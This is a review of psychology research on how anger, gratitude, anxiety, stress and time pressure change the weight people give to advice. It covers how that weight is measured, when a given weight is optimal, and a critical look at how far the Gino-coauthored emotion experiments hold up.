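# How emotion, stress and time pressure change the weight decision-makers give to advice

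## How the weight of advice is measured

Advice taking means revising a judgment after learning what someone else thinks. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1990s, most of them with numerical questions. A person estimates a quantity, sees an estimate from another person or a computer, and may then change the answer. People usually move their estimate towards the advice, but by less than half the distance, and they would often be more accurate if they moved it further.

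Anger, fear, lack of sleep and time pressure may also change how far people move toward advice, leading them to dismiss it or rely on it more. This matters wherever people make decisions under bad conditions, such as in a hospital at night or in a government during a crisis, and the adviser is now often an AI system. To find out whether these states change how people use advice, and whether the change does harm, researchers need a measure of how much weight people gave the advice and a standard for how much they should have given it.

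### The judge-advisor system

Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, a design that Sniezek and Buckley set out in 1995. The decision-maker, called the judge in the experimental literature, first makes an estimate alone, such as the calories in a dish, the year of a historical event or the number of coins in a jar. The decision-maker then sees the adviser's estimate and gives a final one, which may be the same as the first. Some experiments pay for accuracy. In 111 of the 129 samples in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), decision-makers dealt with the adviser through a computer, and in only two did they meet the adviser face to face.

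The standard measure is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a decision-maker guesses from a photograph that a stranger weighs 150 pounds. An adviser says 170, and the decision-maker settles on 156. The estimate has moved 6 of the 20 pounds between the two guesses, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if the decision-maker had stayed at 150 and 1 if they had moved to 170.

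Some answers fall outside that range. A final estimate of 180 gives a weight of 1.5, and one of 144 gives −0.3. Researchers usually set such values to the nearer limit, 1 or 0. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, did so in their second experiment and changed fewer than 5% of the scores. Other researchers discard them. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, 97% of 792 final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice, and the researchers dropped the rest. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* excludes only weights above 1.3 or below −1.3.

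The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. Researchers treat those trials as missing. In one experiment in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, such trials made up 4.64% of the weights. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, a small change can produce an extreme weight. If the first estimate is 150 and the advice is 151, a final estimate of 153 gives a weight of 3, whatever caused the change. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, object to such ratios on measurement grounds and propose estimating the weight by regression.

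These conventions affect few trials in an ordinary experiment, but they could matter more in research on emotion. A decision-maker who resents the adviser might react against the advice by lowering an estimate from 150 to 144. The usual correction changes this negative score to 0, the same score given to someone who ignored the advice. Bailey and colleagues point out that setting negative values to zero also biases the average towards showing that people take advice.

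### When the answer is a choice

When people must choose between options, such as two diagnoses, experiments measure the weight of advice by counting decisions, because a person cannot move part of the way from one option to another. Much of the research on AI advisers uses such choices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 of these experiments on AI advice and describes two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice.

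Agreement with advice is a weaker measure than switching to it, because a person who would have chosen the same option anyway counts as having followed the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give this as the reason some researchers prefer to count switches. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts switches only in cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. Experiments can measure switching only if they record a decision before showing the advice, and some instead present the advice together with the question.

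To measure whether people were wise to follow advice, researchers have to separate good advice from bad, which neither count does. In *Adjust for Trust*, overreliance is the fraction of wrong AI recommendations that people switched to, and underreliance is the fraction of correct ones that they did not switch to. A deadline that raised the switch fraction from 30% to 50% could have increased overreliance, reduced underreliance, or both, and researchers would need both rates to know which.

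### Two decisions inside one average

Weights usually cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because many people keep their own answer, average it with the advice or adopt the advice outright. An average weight of 0.3 therefore usually doesn't mean that each person moved about a third of the way toward the advice. In four experiments that Soll and Larrick published in 2009, people chose one of the two estimates in close to half of all cases and averaged them in about a fifth, according to *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015).

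Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore split the process into two stages. At the first stage the decision-maker declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only those who compromise reach the second stage, where they settle how far to move. The average weight then follows from both:

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average movement)

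Very different groups can produce the same average weight. If 40% of people decline the advice and 60% move exactly halfway towards it, the average is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if 70% decline the advice and 30% adopt it fully. Statisticians can use a dual-hurdle model to estimate how a condition affects each stage of the decision separately.

Separating the stages changes the explanation for some known results. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed experiments in which people gave more weight to an algorithm than to other people, and traced the difference to the first stage, where people more often adopted the algorithm's answer outright. Similarly, Schultze and Chen found that Chinese students gave advice an average weight of 0.44 and German students 0.37, mainly because fewer of the Chinese students ignored the advice and more of them gave it the same weight as their own answer.

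The largest application so far is *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper that meta-analyses over 100,000 observations from 49 experiments. Overall, people compromised most often and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. The experiments varied widely, though, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

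The two stages may matter a good deal for studies of stress and time pressure. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first choice as needing little effort and the averaging as needing more. If a deadline makes people save effort, more of them might decline the advice and more might adopt it, and these changes could cancel out in the mean weight. An experiment that reports only that mean would then find no effect of the deadline, even though people had changed how they used advice.

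### What is typical

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 effects from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of advice of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true average may be somewhat lower, because the pattern of results suggested that some studies with low weights were never published.

They also looked for moderators, or conditions that change how strongly advice affects the final judgment. When they tested the candidates together, what participants had heard about the adviser stood out. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. Age, gender and the individualism of the country made no detectable difference. When the adviser's description was neutral, people moved 55% of the way on subjective or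 uncertain matters, such as a sales forecast, and 35% on questions with a definite answer.

Bailey and colleagues coded twelve features, but not emotion, stress or time pressure. Their data include the film-clip experiments on anger and anxiety and an experiment on sleep loss, but the analysis did not separate participants by their state. The best summary of the field therefore gives no evidence either way on whether that state matters. Such effects could still explain some of the variation in weights, since chance differences between samples accounted for less than 1% of it and most of the rest was between conditions within the same study.

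### How much weight advice deserves

The average weight of 0.39 is below 0.5, which researchers usually consider rational when the decision-maker and adviser are equally accurate. They call the tendency to give advice less than its optimal weight "egocentric discounting". One common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. Pressure may make one of the two more accurate than the other, in which case 0.5 is no longer the right benchmark.

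Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, and that their errors are independent. Let J be the variance (the average squared size) of the decision-maker's errors, and A the variance of the adviser's. A final estimate that gives the advice weight w contains a share 1 − w of the first error and a share w of the second. Its expected squared error is

(1 − w)²J + w²A

Setting the derivative with respect to w, −2(1 − w)J + 2wA, to zero gives the optimal weight:

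w* = J / (J + A)

Any other weight adds an excess error of

(w − w*)²(J + A)

When J and A are both 100, the optimal weight, w*, is 0.5. If a deadline makes the decision-maker's own estimates worse, so that J rises to 300 while A stays at 100, w* rises to 300/400, or 0.75. Bednarik and Schultze derive the same rule and use this three-to-one case as their example.

| Own error variance (J) | Adviser's error variance (A) | Weight given to advice | Expected squared error | Excess over the best possible |
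|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 58 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.3 | 156 | 81 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.75 | 75 | 0 |

Taking more advice under pressure can therefore be correct. A decision-maker whose weight on advice rises from 0.3 when calm to 0.5 when rushed seems more easily swayed, but still gives the advice too little weight. If the weight stays at 0.3, the usual measure shows no effect of pressure, even though ignoring the adviser now does ten times as much harm.

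If the same crisis also makes the adviser less accurate, so that A rises to 300 too, the optimal weight falls back to 0.5. If the adviser and the decision-maker have read the same misleading report, their errors are no longer independent, and combining their estimates removes less of the error. If the adviser is biased, the optimal weight has to be calculated differently.

People also have to know how accurate they are. Bednarik and Schultze represent mistakes about this with a factor p, which multiplies the true ratio of the adviser's error variance (A) to the decision-maker's (J). The decision-maker gives the advice a weight of 1/(1 + pA/J). A p of 1 means an accurate view, and a p above 1 means that the decision-maker is too confident relative to the adviser. Someone whose error variance has tripled without their noticing has a p of 3, keeps the weight at 0.5 and has the excess of 25 shown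 in the table.

In ordinary experiments with coins or calories, researchers rarely know J and A for each participant, so they have to work out the optimal weight from assumptions about who is better. Schultze and Chen built a task in which the optimal weight is known. Participants estimate a region's annual rainfall from a few imperfect measurements, and a simulated adviser works from other measurements of equal precision. An adviser with twice as many measurements as the participant should get a weight of two thirds. In the first experiment, with 83 German students, participants correctly gave more weight to advisers with more measurements, but they gave an equally informed adviser 0.44 where 0.5 was correct. When they had no measurements themselves and the adviser had at least one, they gave the advice 0.89 where 1 was correct. When the adviser was guessing, they gave it 0.08 where 0 was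 correct. The participants knew how many measurements each side had, so ignorance of the adviser's evidence cannot fully explain egocentric discounting.

### Emotion, stress and time pressure in the laboratory

An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated to the decision at hand, such as a quarrel at home before a meeting at work. Experimenters usually create one with a film clip, or by asking participants to write about an event that made them angry or grateful. They then present the estimation task as a separate study. This can also be done online. *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* describes an online procedure for inducing emotion before participants estimate the number of coins in a jar. Because the clip or memory is unrelated to the coins, a difference in the weight of advice between the groups cannot be a reasoned response to the adviser.

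An integral emotion comes from the decision, the advice or the adviser. An experimenter can produce it by having the adviser insult the participant or do them a favour, or by attaching a frightening outcome to the decision. The results are harder to interpret because an insult, for example, both angers the participant and gives them information about the adviser, and either could lower the weight of advice.

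State anxiety is a passing feeling of worry, as opposed to an anxious personality. Researchers can induce it by showing participants film clips, threatening them with a mild electric shock, or telling them they will soon have to give a speech. They then use a short questionnaire to check whether participants feel anxious.

Acute stress is a short-lived reaction of body and mind to a threat or demand. The best-known way to induce it is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic aloud before an unresponsive panel. Another procedure has them hold a hand in ice-cold water. Researchers often confirm the reaction by measuring the hormone cortisol in saliva. Cortisol takes twenty minutes or more to peak, so researchers have to plan when participants receive the advice.

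Time pressure is a deadline short enough that people feel they cannot decide in their usual way. Experimenters impose it with a countdown, ideally shorter than the time people took in a pilot study with no limit. Because the deadline only counts as time pressure if people feel it, careful experiments also ask participants how rushed they felt. Emotion, stress and time pressure overlap, because a countdown can make people anxious and a stress test nearly always does.

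Anger and anxiety are both unpleasant, but psychologists expect them to have opposite effects on advice taking because they involve different appraisals, or judgments about a situation. Anger goes with a sense of certainty about what happened and blame of another person, while anxiety goes with uncertainty and a feeling of having little control. If these appraisals carry over to an unrelated task, an angry person should trust their own first estimate too much and an anxious person too little.

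In Bednarik and Schultze's terms, anger would raise p above 1 and anxiety would lower it below 1. When the two estimates are equally good, a p of 2 lowers the weight of advice to 0.33 and a p of 0.5 raises it to 0.67. Both weights are equally far from the optimum of 0.5 and reduce accuracy by the same amount, although only the angry person would look stubborn. If the adviser is incompetent, the anxious person, who relies on the advice whatever its quality, loses more accuracy.

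## The original experiments on anger, gratitude and anxiety

Two papers supply most of the direct evidence that a passing emotion changes the weight people give to advice. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) reported that anger lowered the weight and gratitude raised it. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported that anxiety raised it, even when the advice was bad. The raw data behind both papers are unavailable, as the next section discusses, so the figures here are only those the researchers reported.

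Both papers studied incidental emotions. The researchers regarded this as a conservative test because they expected emotions about the adviser or the decision itself to have larger effects, but neither paper tested that.

### Anger and gratitude

In the first experiment of the 2008 paper, 109 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University sat in private cubicles and did what they believed were two unrelated studies. They first estimated the weights of three strangers from photographs. They then rated how strongly they felt each of 19 emotions, as a baseline, and watched one of three film clips, assigned at random and each less than four minutes long. The clips showed a man being treated unfairly, a man receiving an unexpected favour from his coworkers, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Students who saw either of the first two clips then wrote about how they would feel in the man's place, while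 those who saw the fish wrote about their daily activities.

The photographs then reappeared, each with an estimate that supposedly came from another participant. The researchers had made up these estimates, which were between 2 and 10 pounds above or below the true weight, and everyone saw the same ones. Participants then estimated the weights again. They rated the emotions the clip had caused only after this, because earlier research suggested that naming a feeling weakens its influence. On a scale from 0 to 8, people who saw the unfair treatment reported an average anger of 5.5, against 1.4 for those who saw the fish. People who saw the gratitude clip reported an average gratitude of 5.5, against 2.8.

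The reported mean weight of advice was 0.17 for angry participants, 0.27 for neutral ones and 0.55 for grateful ones. At these weights, the person in the earlier example, who first guesses 150 pounds and then sees advice of 170, would settle on 153.4 if angry, 155.4 if neutral and 161 if grateful. Gratitude had a larger effect than anger, perhaps partly because neutral participants already gave the advice so little weight that anger could not lower it much further.

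These are big differences for a short film clip to produce. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the gap between advisers who sounded expert and those who sounded poor was only 16 percentage points. The reported gap between grateful and angry participants was 38 points, although they had all heard the same thing about the adviser.

Gino and Schweitzer calculated the weight from the size of each movement, ignoring its direction. An angry participant who reacted against the advice and dropped from 150 to 144 would score 0.3, the same as one who moved toward it and rose to 156. If anger made any participants move away from the advice, the reported mean of 0.17 overstates how receptive angry participants were.

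The second experiment had 107 participants, nearly all of them students, and added questions about trust. The weights were almost the same, at 0.18, 0.26 and 0.52.

### Whether the shifts improved accuracy

The advice in these experiments was good, so people who used more of it should have ended up closer to the truth. The table shows the average errors in pounds. Each first error is the sum of the reported final error and the reported improvement.

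| Experiment and state | Weight of advice | First error | Final error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, angry | 0.17 | 24.05 | 19.40 | 4.65 |
| 1, neutral | 0.27 | 21.82 | 17.29 | 4.53 |
| 1, grateful | 0.55 | 23.15 | 13.63 | 9.52 |
| 2, angry | 0.18 | 24.31 | 20.82 | 3.49 |
| 2, neutral | 0.26 | 24.20 | 18.74 | 5.46 |
| 2, grateful | 0.52 | 23.82 | 15.52 | 8.30 |

Grateful participants improved the most in both experiments. The evidence on anger is weaker. The paper's abstract states that neutral participants were more accurate than angry ones, but the paper reports no direct test of that difference. In the first experiment, angry participants improved slightly more than neutral ones, although they gave the advice less weight, and the gap of about 2 pounds between the two groups' final errors already existed in their first estimates. Angry participants improved less than neutral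 ones only in the second experiment. In that experiment, the grateful group improved significantly more than the neutral group. The paper also describes the grateful group's final estimates as significantly more accurate, but the reported p-value of 0.097 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Gratitude helped because it moved participants closer to the optimal weight. First estimates missed by about 23 pounds on average, so the decision-maker's average squared error, J, was at least 23², or 529. The advice missed by between 2 and 10 pounds, so the adviser's average squared error, A, was about 41 if every miss in that range was equally likely. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the optimal weight was at least 529/570, or 0.93. Even the grateful participants gave the advice far less weight than that, but they could not have known how good it was because they believed it came from someone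 like themselves. A weight of 0.5 is sensible for such an adviser, and the grateful group came close to it.

With a different adviser, the same emotions could have the opposite effect on accuracy. A change in weight improves accuracy when the optimal weight is closer to the new weight than to the old one, which means it lies on the new weight's side of the midpoint between them. For neutral and grateful participants in the first experiment, the midpoint is 0.41, so gratitude improves accuracy if the adviser's error variance is less than about 1.4 times the decision-maker's. For neutral and angry participants, the midpoint is 0.22, so anger improves accuracy only with a very poor adviser, one whose error variance is more than about 3.5 times the decision-maker's.

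### Trust as the link between emotion and advice

It isn't obvious why a film about an unfairly treated man would affect people's opinion of a stranger's skill at guessing weights. The proposed explanation comes from *Feeling and Believing* (Dunn and Schweitzer, 2005), which reports five studies on emotion and trust. It builds on an older theory that people making a complex judgment ask themselves how they feel about it and often overlook where the feeling came from. In the best-known demonstration of this theory, people rated their lives as more satisfying on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the difference disappeared when researchers first drew their attention to the weather.

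Dunn and Schweitzer added that the mistake is more likely when the emotion fits the judgment. Anger and gratitude are usually about something another person did, whereas guilt and pride are about one's own actions and sadness is usually about circumstances. A manager who leaves a meeting angry with a client may mistake that anger for a feeling about the subordinate who walks in next, but a manager who leaves feeling guilty is less likely to make this mistake.

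They tested this on 161 people at a train station, who wrote about an emotional event in their lives and rated how much they trusted a coworker or acquaintance. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 5.74 after writing about gratitude, 5.12 after pride, 5.07 after guilt and 4.47 after anger. Participants rated the events involving guilt as at least as unpleasant as those involving anger, so unpleasantness alone cannot explain the angry group's low trust.

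Two of the other studies found conditions under which the effect disappeared. In a laboratory study, students watched a happy or an angry clip and then rated how much they trusted a young man they had seen in a filmed interview. The happy students trusted him more, by 5.44 to 4.87. Other students first read an on-screen message saying that short film clips can influence people's emotions, and their ratings were almost equal, at 5.39 for the happy students and 5.33 for the angry ones. They were just as happy or angry as the students who had not read the message, but they seem to have stopped treating the feeling as information about the man.

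In Dunn and Schweitzer's last study, 175 students rated their trust in a fellow student. When they barely knew the person, average trust was 4.45 in the angry group, 5.06 in the neutral group and 5.77 in the grateful group. When they knew the person well, the emotion made no detectable difference. Trust in close acquaintances was already high, which may have hidden a small effect of gratitude, but angry and grateful students gave nearly identical ratings. This limits what the advice experiments can show about ordinary working life, because their adviser was an anonymous stranger and many real decision-makers have known their advisers for years.

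Gino and Schweitzer used the second experiment in their 2008 paper to test whether trust was a mediator, meaning that emotion changed how much people used advice by changing how much they trusted the adviser. Before showing participants the advice, they told them it came from "Participant 11" and asked ten questions about this person, including whether Participant 11 would repay a $40 loan and whether participants would give Participant 11 an important letter to post. Average trust was 2.39 out of 7 in the angry group, 2.84 in the neutral group and 4.67 in the grateful group.

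They then compared two regressions. In the first, being grateful rather than angry was associated with a 0.34 increase in the weight of advice. In the second, which also included trust, that difference fell to 0.12, and each extra point of trust was associated with a 0.10 increase in the weight. Trust therefore accounted statistically for about two thirds of the difference between the groups.

That result fits the explanation but does not prove it. The researchers manipulated emotion but only measured trust, so a more positive view of everything might have raised both the trust ratings and the weight of advice. The test also left out the neutral group, so it cannot show how much of anger's own effect was due to trust. Most of the ten questions were about honesty and kindness, and only one was about whether participants could rely on information from Participant 11. If emotion does work through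 trust, it makes people discount an adviser's competence because of how they feel about the adviser's character.

### Anger and other people's point of view

Anger may also make people worse at considering what somebody else sees or knows. *Losing your temper and your perspective* (Yip and Schweitzer, 2019) tested this in six studies. In the first, 126 participants wrote either about the event that had made them angriest in their lives or about a typical evening. They then had to email a client in California, three hours behind them, to propose times for a call. In the neutral group, 72% gave the times in the client's time zone, compared with 52% in the angry group.

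Another study showed participants a photograph of a man at a desk with a number in front of him that read 16 from the viewer's side and 91 from his. When asked what number was in front of the man, 42% of neutral participants and 39% of sad ones mentioned 91, compared with 21% of angry ones. In a third study, which used a chess position, the researchers traced the effect to arousal, the bodily state of being energised and alert.

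This could add to egocentric discounting, because an angry person would make less effort to imagine the adviser's reasons. But the tasks in these studies did not involve advice, so the connection is an inference. Yip and Schweitzer also cite earlier research in which anxiety reduced perspective-taking, yet anxious people reportedly take more advice. Reduced perspective-taking alone therefore does not determine whether people give advice more or less weight.

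### Anxiety and the demand for advice

The 2012 paper contains eight experiments, which Brooks (2013) also included as a chapter of a doctoral dissertation, *Worry at Work*. The first experiment separated two decisions that most advice research combines, whether to ask for advice and how much of it to use. In it, 102 students estimated weights from photographs, earning a $1 bonus for each estimate within ten pounds of the truth. Half then watched a clip of a mountain-climbing accident from the film *Vertical Limit*, and the other half watched footage of the Great Barrier Reef. Before the second round of estimates, the researchers asked the students once whether they wanted to see another participant's answers.

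Reportedly, 90% of anxious students and 72% of neutral students chose to see the advice. Among those who did, the anxious students gave it an average weight of 0.55 and the neutral students 0.39. These weights come only from students who wanted advice, who may differ from the rest. If those who declined count as giving the advice a weight of 0, the average over everyone is about 0.50 for the anxious group and 0.28 for the neutral group. An experiment that showed everyone the advice would have missed part of this difference.

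The advice was within 5% of each person's true weight, so asking for it was a good idea. The anxious students had no particular reason to know it was that accurate, and their anxiety came from an unrelated film about climbers.

Later experiments changed the task and the source of the anxiety. In the fourth experiment, 122 students and other adults estimated the value of coins in jars, wrote about either a time when they had felt very anxious or a typical evening, and then saw another person's estimates. The anxious group gave this advice a reported weight of 0.61, compared with 0.36 for the neutral group.

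In the third experiment, 79 students chose from five possible answers to a mathematics problem instead of making estimates. They had three minutes, with a $5 bonus for the right answer. While they worked, they listened through headphones to either the theme from *Psycho*, to make them anxious, or a neutral air from Handel's *Water Music*. The problem was harder than it looked, and nobody in a pilot group of 35 solved it in the time allowed. Each student had a handwritten note recommending one of the answers, supposedly from an earlier participant who had been given five minutes. Of the anxious students, 68% chose the recommended answer, compared with 41% of the neutral ones.

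The students saw the note before forming an answer, so these percentages measure how often they agreed with the advice, not how often they changed their minds. About one in five would have picked the same option by guessing, which means that fewer than 68% of the anxious students were actually following the advice. Guessing should affect both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. The anxious students also rated the advice as better (5.07 out of 7, against 4.27), though neither group could check it in the time available.

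### Self-confidence, and the contrast with anger

The second of the eight experiments compared anxiety directly with anger. It used 127 students, the weight-guessing task, and the clips of the climbing accident, the unfair treatment and the reef. This time every participant received advice. The reported weights given to advice were 0.51 for anxious participants, 0.36 for neutral ones and 0.21 for angry ones.

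*The influence of emotion on trust* objects that methods used in research on political behaviour to produce one emotion often produce others as well. This objection applies to such experiments generally, but judging by the reported ratings, it was not a serious problem here. Participants who saw the climbing accident were about as low in anger as the neutral group, and those who saw the unfair treatment were about as low in anxiety as that group. The two clips seem to have produced distinct emotions with opposite effects on advice.

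Gino and colleagues attributed the difference to participants' confidence in their own estimates. They asked participants to rate statements such as "I think my initial estimates are accurate". Average confidence was 3.21 out of 7 in the anxious group, 4.09 in the neutral group and 4.84 in the angry group. When they added confidence to the regression, the standardised effect of anxiety on the weight of advice fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of anger shrank from −0.28 to −0.11.

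The 2008 paper attributes the reported effect of anger to angry participants trusting the adviser less, while the 2012 paper attributes it to their trusting themselves more. Both explanations could be true, but they would require different remedies. Better evidence of the adviser's reliability might help people who distrust the adviser, while people who are too sure of their own answer may need evidence that it is doubtful. No experiment in either paper measured both trust and self-confidence, so the relative size of the two effects is unknown.

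The fourth experiment tested a rival explanation for anxiety's effect on advice-taking, which was that worry takes up attention and a distracted person might accept advice to save effort. After the writing task, participants did a Stroop task, in which they typed the colour of a word's letters even when the word named another colour. Mismatched words slowed the anxious group by 8.33 seconds on average and the neutral group by 3.85 seconds, so anxiety interfered with thinking. But participants gave the advice more weight if they were less confident, not if they slowed down more.

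That counts against distraction, although the Stroop task covers only one kind of mental effort. It doesn't establish confidence as the cause either, because the researchers never varied confidence separately from anxiety. In the second experiment, half the participants answered the confidence questions after giving their final estimates, so the advice could have affected their answers. The account of the third experiment in *Worry at Work* also contains an error. Brooks states that anxious participants were less confident but prints an average of 3.62 for them and 3.00 for the neutral group. The regression results are consistent with the statement, so the two averages are probably swapped.

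If the explanation is right, anxiety seems to have corrected people's confidence more than it damaged it. In Bednarik and Schultze's terms, a p of 1 means an accurate view. If participants and the stranger were equally accurate, the neutral weight of 0.36 implies a p of about 1.8, which is the usual overconfidence, and the angry weight of 0.21 implies a p of 3.8. The anxious weight of 0.51 implies a p of almost exactly 1, so anxious participants treated the stranger's estimate as about as good as their own.

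Whether this makes people more accurate depends on the adviser. The next table applies the three reported weights to a decision-maker whose error variance is 100, again assuming unbiased estimates and independent errors. Someone who ignored the advice would have an expected squared error of 100 in every row.

| Adviser's error variance | Optimal weight | Angry (0.21) | Neutral (0.36) | Anxious (0.51) |
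|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 64 | 44 | 31 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 67 | 54 | 50 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 93 | 128 |

When the adviser is good or equal to the decision-maker, the anxious person does best and the angry person worst. With a poor adviser the order reverses, and the anxious person would have done better to ignore the advice. Advice makes a final estimate worse whenever the person gives it more than twice the optimal weight. Angry and neutral people rarely exceed that limit because they start from low weights, but someone who gives every adviser about half the weight will exceed it whenever the adviser is bad enough.

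### Telling good advice from bad

Anxious people would avoid this harm if they gave less weight to worse advisers, but the researchers reported that anxious participants did not do so in the last four experiments. Three of those experiments compared a better source of advice with a worse one, and their averages are below.

| Experiment and measure | Better and worse source | Neutral | Anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
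| 5a, rated quality of advice (1 to 7) | Reasonable or unreasonable estimate | 5.44 and 3.86 | 5.56 and 5.29 |
| 5c, weight of advice | Accurate 80% or 50% of the time | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.56 and 0.60 |
| 6, weight of advice | Without or with a conflict of interest | 0.34 and 0.15 | 0.58 and 0.61 |

In Experiment 5a, conducted online, 103 American adults judged other people's estimates of the coins in three jars but made no estimates themselves. The reasonable advice was the average of guesses collected earlier from 79 other people, and the unreasonable advice was two standard deviations higher. Neutral participants rated the unreasonable advice much lower than the reasonable advice, while anxious participants rated the two almost equally.

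Experiment 5b measured the weight of advice instead of ratings. The 189 students received randomly assigned estimates that were reasonable, unreasonably high or unreasonably low. Neutral students gave less weight to both kinds of unreasonable advice than to reasonable advice, while anxious students gave all three about the same weight. However, the direct test of this difference between the groups was inconclusive (reported p = 0.08).

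The two kinds of unreasonable advice also differed in how harmful they were. The pilot guesses were too low by $2.30 on average. The unreasonably high advice was $5.29 above the true value, so it could offset part of the usual error. If the students' first guesses resembled those of the pilot group, they should have given this advice a weight of about 0.44. The unreasonably low advice was $9.90 below the true value, and moving towards it at all would have made a typical guess worse. Anxious students who followed both were probably helped by the high advice and harmed by the low advice. Gino and colleagues reported the weights in this experiment but not the accuracy of the final estimates.

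In Experiment 5c, some of the 118 students heard that the adviser had come within 25 cents of the true value 80% of the time, and others heard 50%. Everyone then saw the same estimates. Neutral students gave the advice a weight of 0.34 if they had heard 80% and 0.11 if they had heard 50%, while anxious students gave the less accurate adviser no less weight.

The anxious students failed to distinguish between the advisers, but they may still have weighted their advice more appropriately than the neutral students did. Someone who comes within 25 cents half the time is very good at this task, given that even the average of 79 pilot guesses missed by $2.30. If the description was true, both advisers deserved well over half the weight. The neutral students noticed the difference but gave both advisers far too little weight.

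In the sixth experiment, 139 students heard that their adviser had extra information about the range of values for each jar. Some also learned that the adviser would earn $1 for every 25 cents by which their final estimate exceeded the true value, so the adviser would profit from misleading them upwards. The others heard that the adviser would earn money only if they were accurate. Neutral students reportedly gave advice from the adviser with the conflict of interest less than half the weight they gave advice from the other, while anxious students ignored the difference.

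The reported p-value for this contrast was just under 0.07. The contrast was clearer among students whose first estimate was below the advice, who had most reason to fear that the adviser was pulling their estimates upwards. In that group, neutral students gave the advice a weight of 0.36 without a conflict and 0.10 when they knew of one, while anxious students gave it weights of 0.47 and 0.52. The difference in how neutral and anxious students responded to the conflict was statistically significant.

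In both conditions, the researchers showed the same reasonable estimates, which were slightly too low on average, so nobody received inflated advice. The experiment tested whether people responded to a warning about the adviser, and the anxious students who did not respond probably lost little by it. When there was no conflict of interest, they came closer to the right weight, because an adviser with extra information deserved more than half.

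With an adviser who did act on the incentive, the cost could be large. If the decision-maker's own estimates are right on average, a constant bias of b adds b² to the adviser's expected squared error, and the optimal weight becomes

w* = J / (J + A + b²)

Suppose that J and A are both 100 and that the adviser inflates every estimate by 20. The optimal weight on the advice falls from 0.5 to 0.17. A neutral person who gives the advice the reported weight of 0.15 has an expected squared error of 84, slightly below the 100 from ignoring it. For an anxious person who gives it the reported 0.61, the expected squared error is 201.

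## How far the emotion findings hold up

Francesca Gino is an author of both papers. In 2023 a committee at Harvard Business School, where she was a professor, found her responsible for research misconduct in a case about four other papers. She denies it. Nobody can re-examine the data behind the two advice papers, so the best check on their results is other researchers' data. Some such data exist for anger and gratitude, and they mostly don't show the original effects.

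### Who has seen the data

The website Many Co-Authors records where the data for Gino's co-authored articles came from and whether the data still exist. Its organisers invited all 143 of her co-authors to answer three questions about each study, and sent Gino a spreadsheet so that she could answer too. They post the replies as submitted, without vetting them.

One question is whether Gino was involved in collecting the data. A study counts if it was run on her survey account or by research assistants she managed, or if she received the data from a third party. The other questions are whether the co-author ever had access to the raw data, exactly as collected, and whether the co-author has the data needed to reproduce the published results.

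Maurice Schweitzer, Gino's only co-author on the 2008 paper on anger and gratitude, told Many Co-Authors that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments. He said he never had access to the raw data and does not have what he would need to reproduce the results. Schweitzer and Alison Wood Brooks both replied about the 2012 paper on anxiety. They agreed about Gino's role in each of its eight experiments, and neither has the data to reproduce any of them.

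| 2012 experiment | Gino involved in data collection | Brooks ever had the raw data | Schweitzer ever had the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Never | Never |
| 4 | Don't know | Don't know | Never |
| 5a | Don't know | Don't know | Never |
| 5b | Yes | Never | Never |
| 5c | Don't know | Yes, but not anymore | Never |
| 6 | Yes | Never | Never |

Experiment 5c, in which students heard how often their adviser had been accurate, is the only one whose raw data either co-author remembers having. Gino may also have collected the data for experiments 4, 5a and 5c, where the answer given was "don't know", so those three do not count as independent of her. The results on anger and gratitude are less secure because they come from the two 2008 experiments and the second 2012 experiment. Gino was involved in all three, and her co-authors never saw the raw data.

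Without the raw data, other researchers can't look for duplicated or altered entries, check whether a few participants produced the whole effect, or recalculate the weights so that a move away from the advice no longer counts as a move towards it. The missing data are not evidence that anyone invented or altered them, because few psychologists published their data in 2008 and files disappear when people change jobs or computers.

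The published summary statistics allow only a check of the arithmetic. For the first 2008 experiment, Gino and Schweitzer's means, standard deviations and group sizes imply a t statistic of about 4.9 for gratitude against the neutral state and 7.1 for gratitude against anger. They reported 4.89 and 6.96, and rounding could explain the differences. Their overall test has 91 error degrees of freedom, but 109 people in three groups would give 106, so it seems to have left out 15 people. Those people probably had an undefined weight in at least one round, since this kind of test drops anyone with a missing value. None of this looks suspicious, but summary statistics can be consistent even when the data are not genuine.

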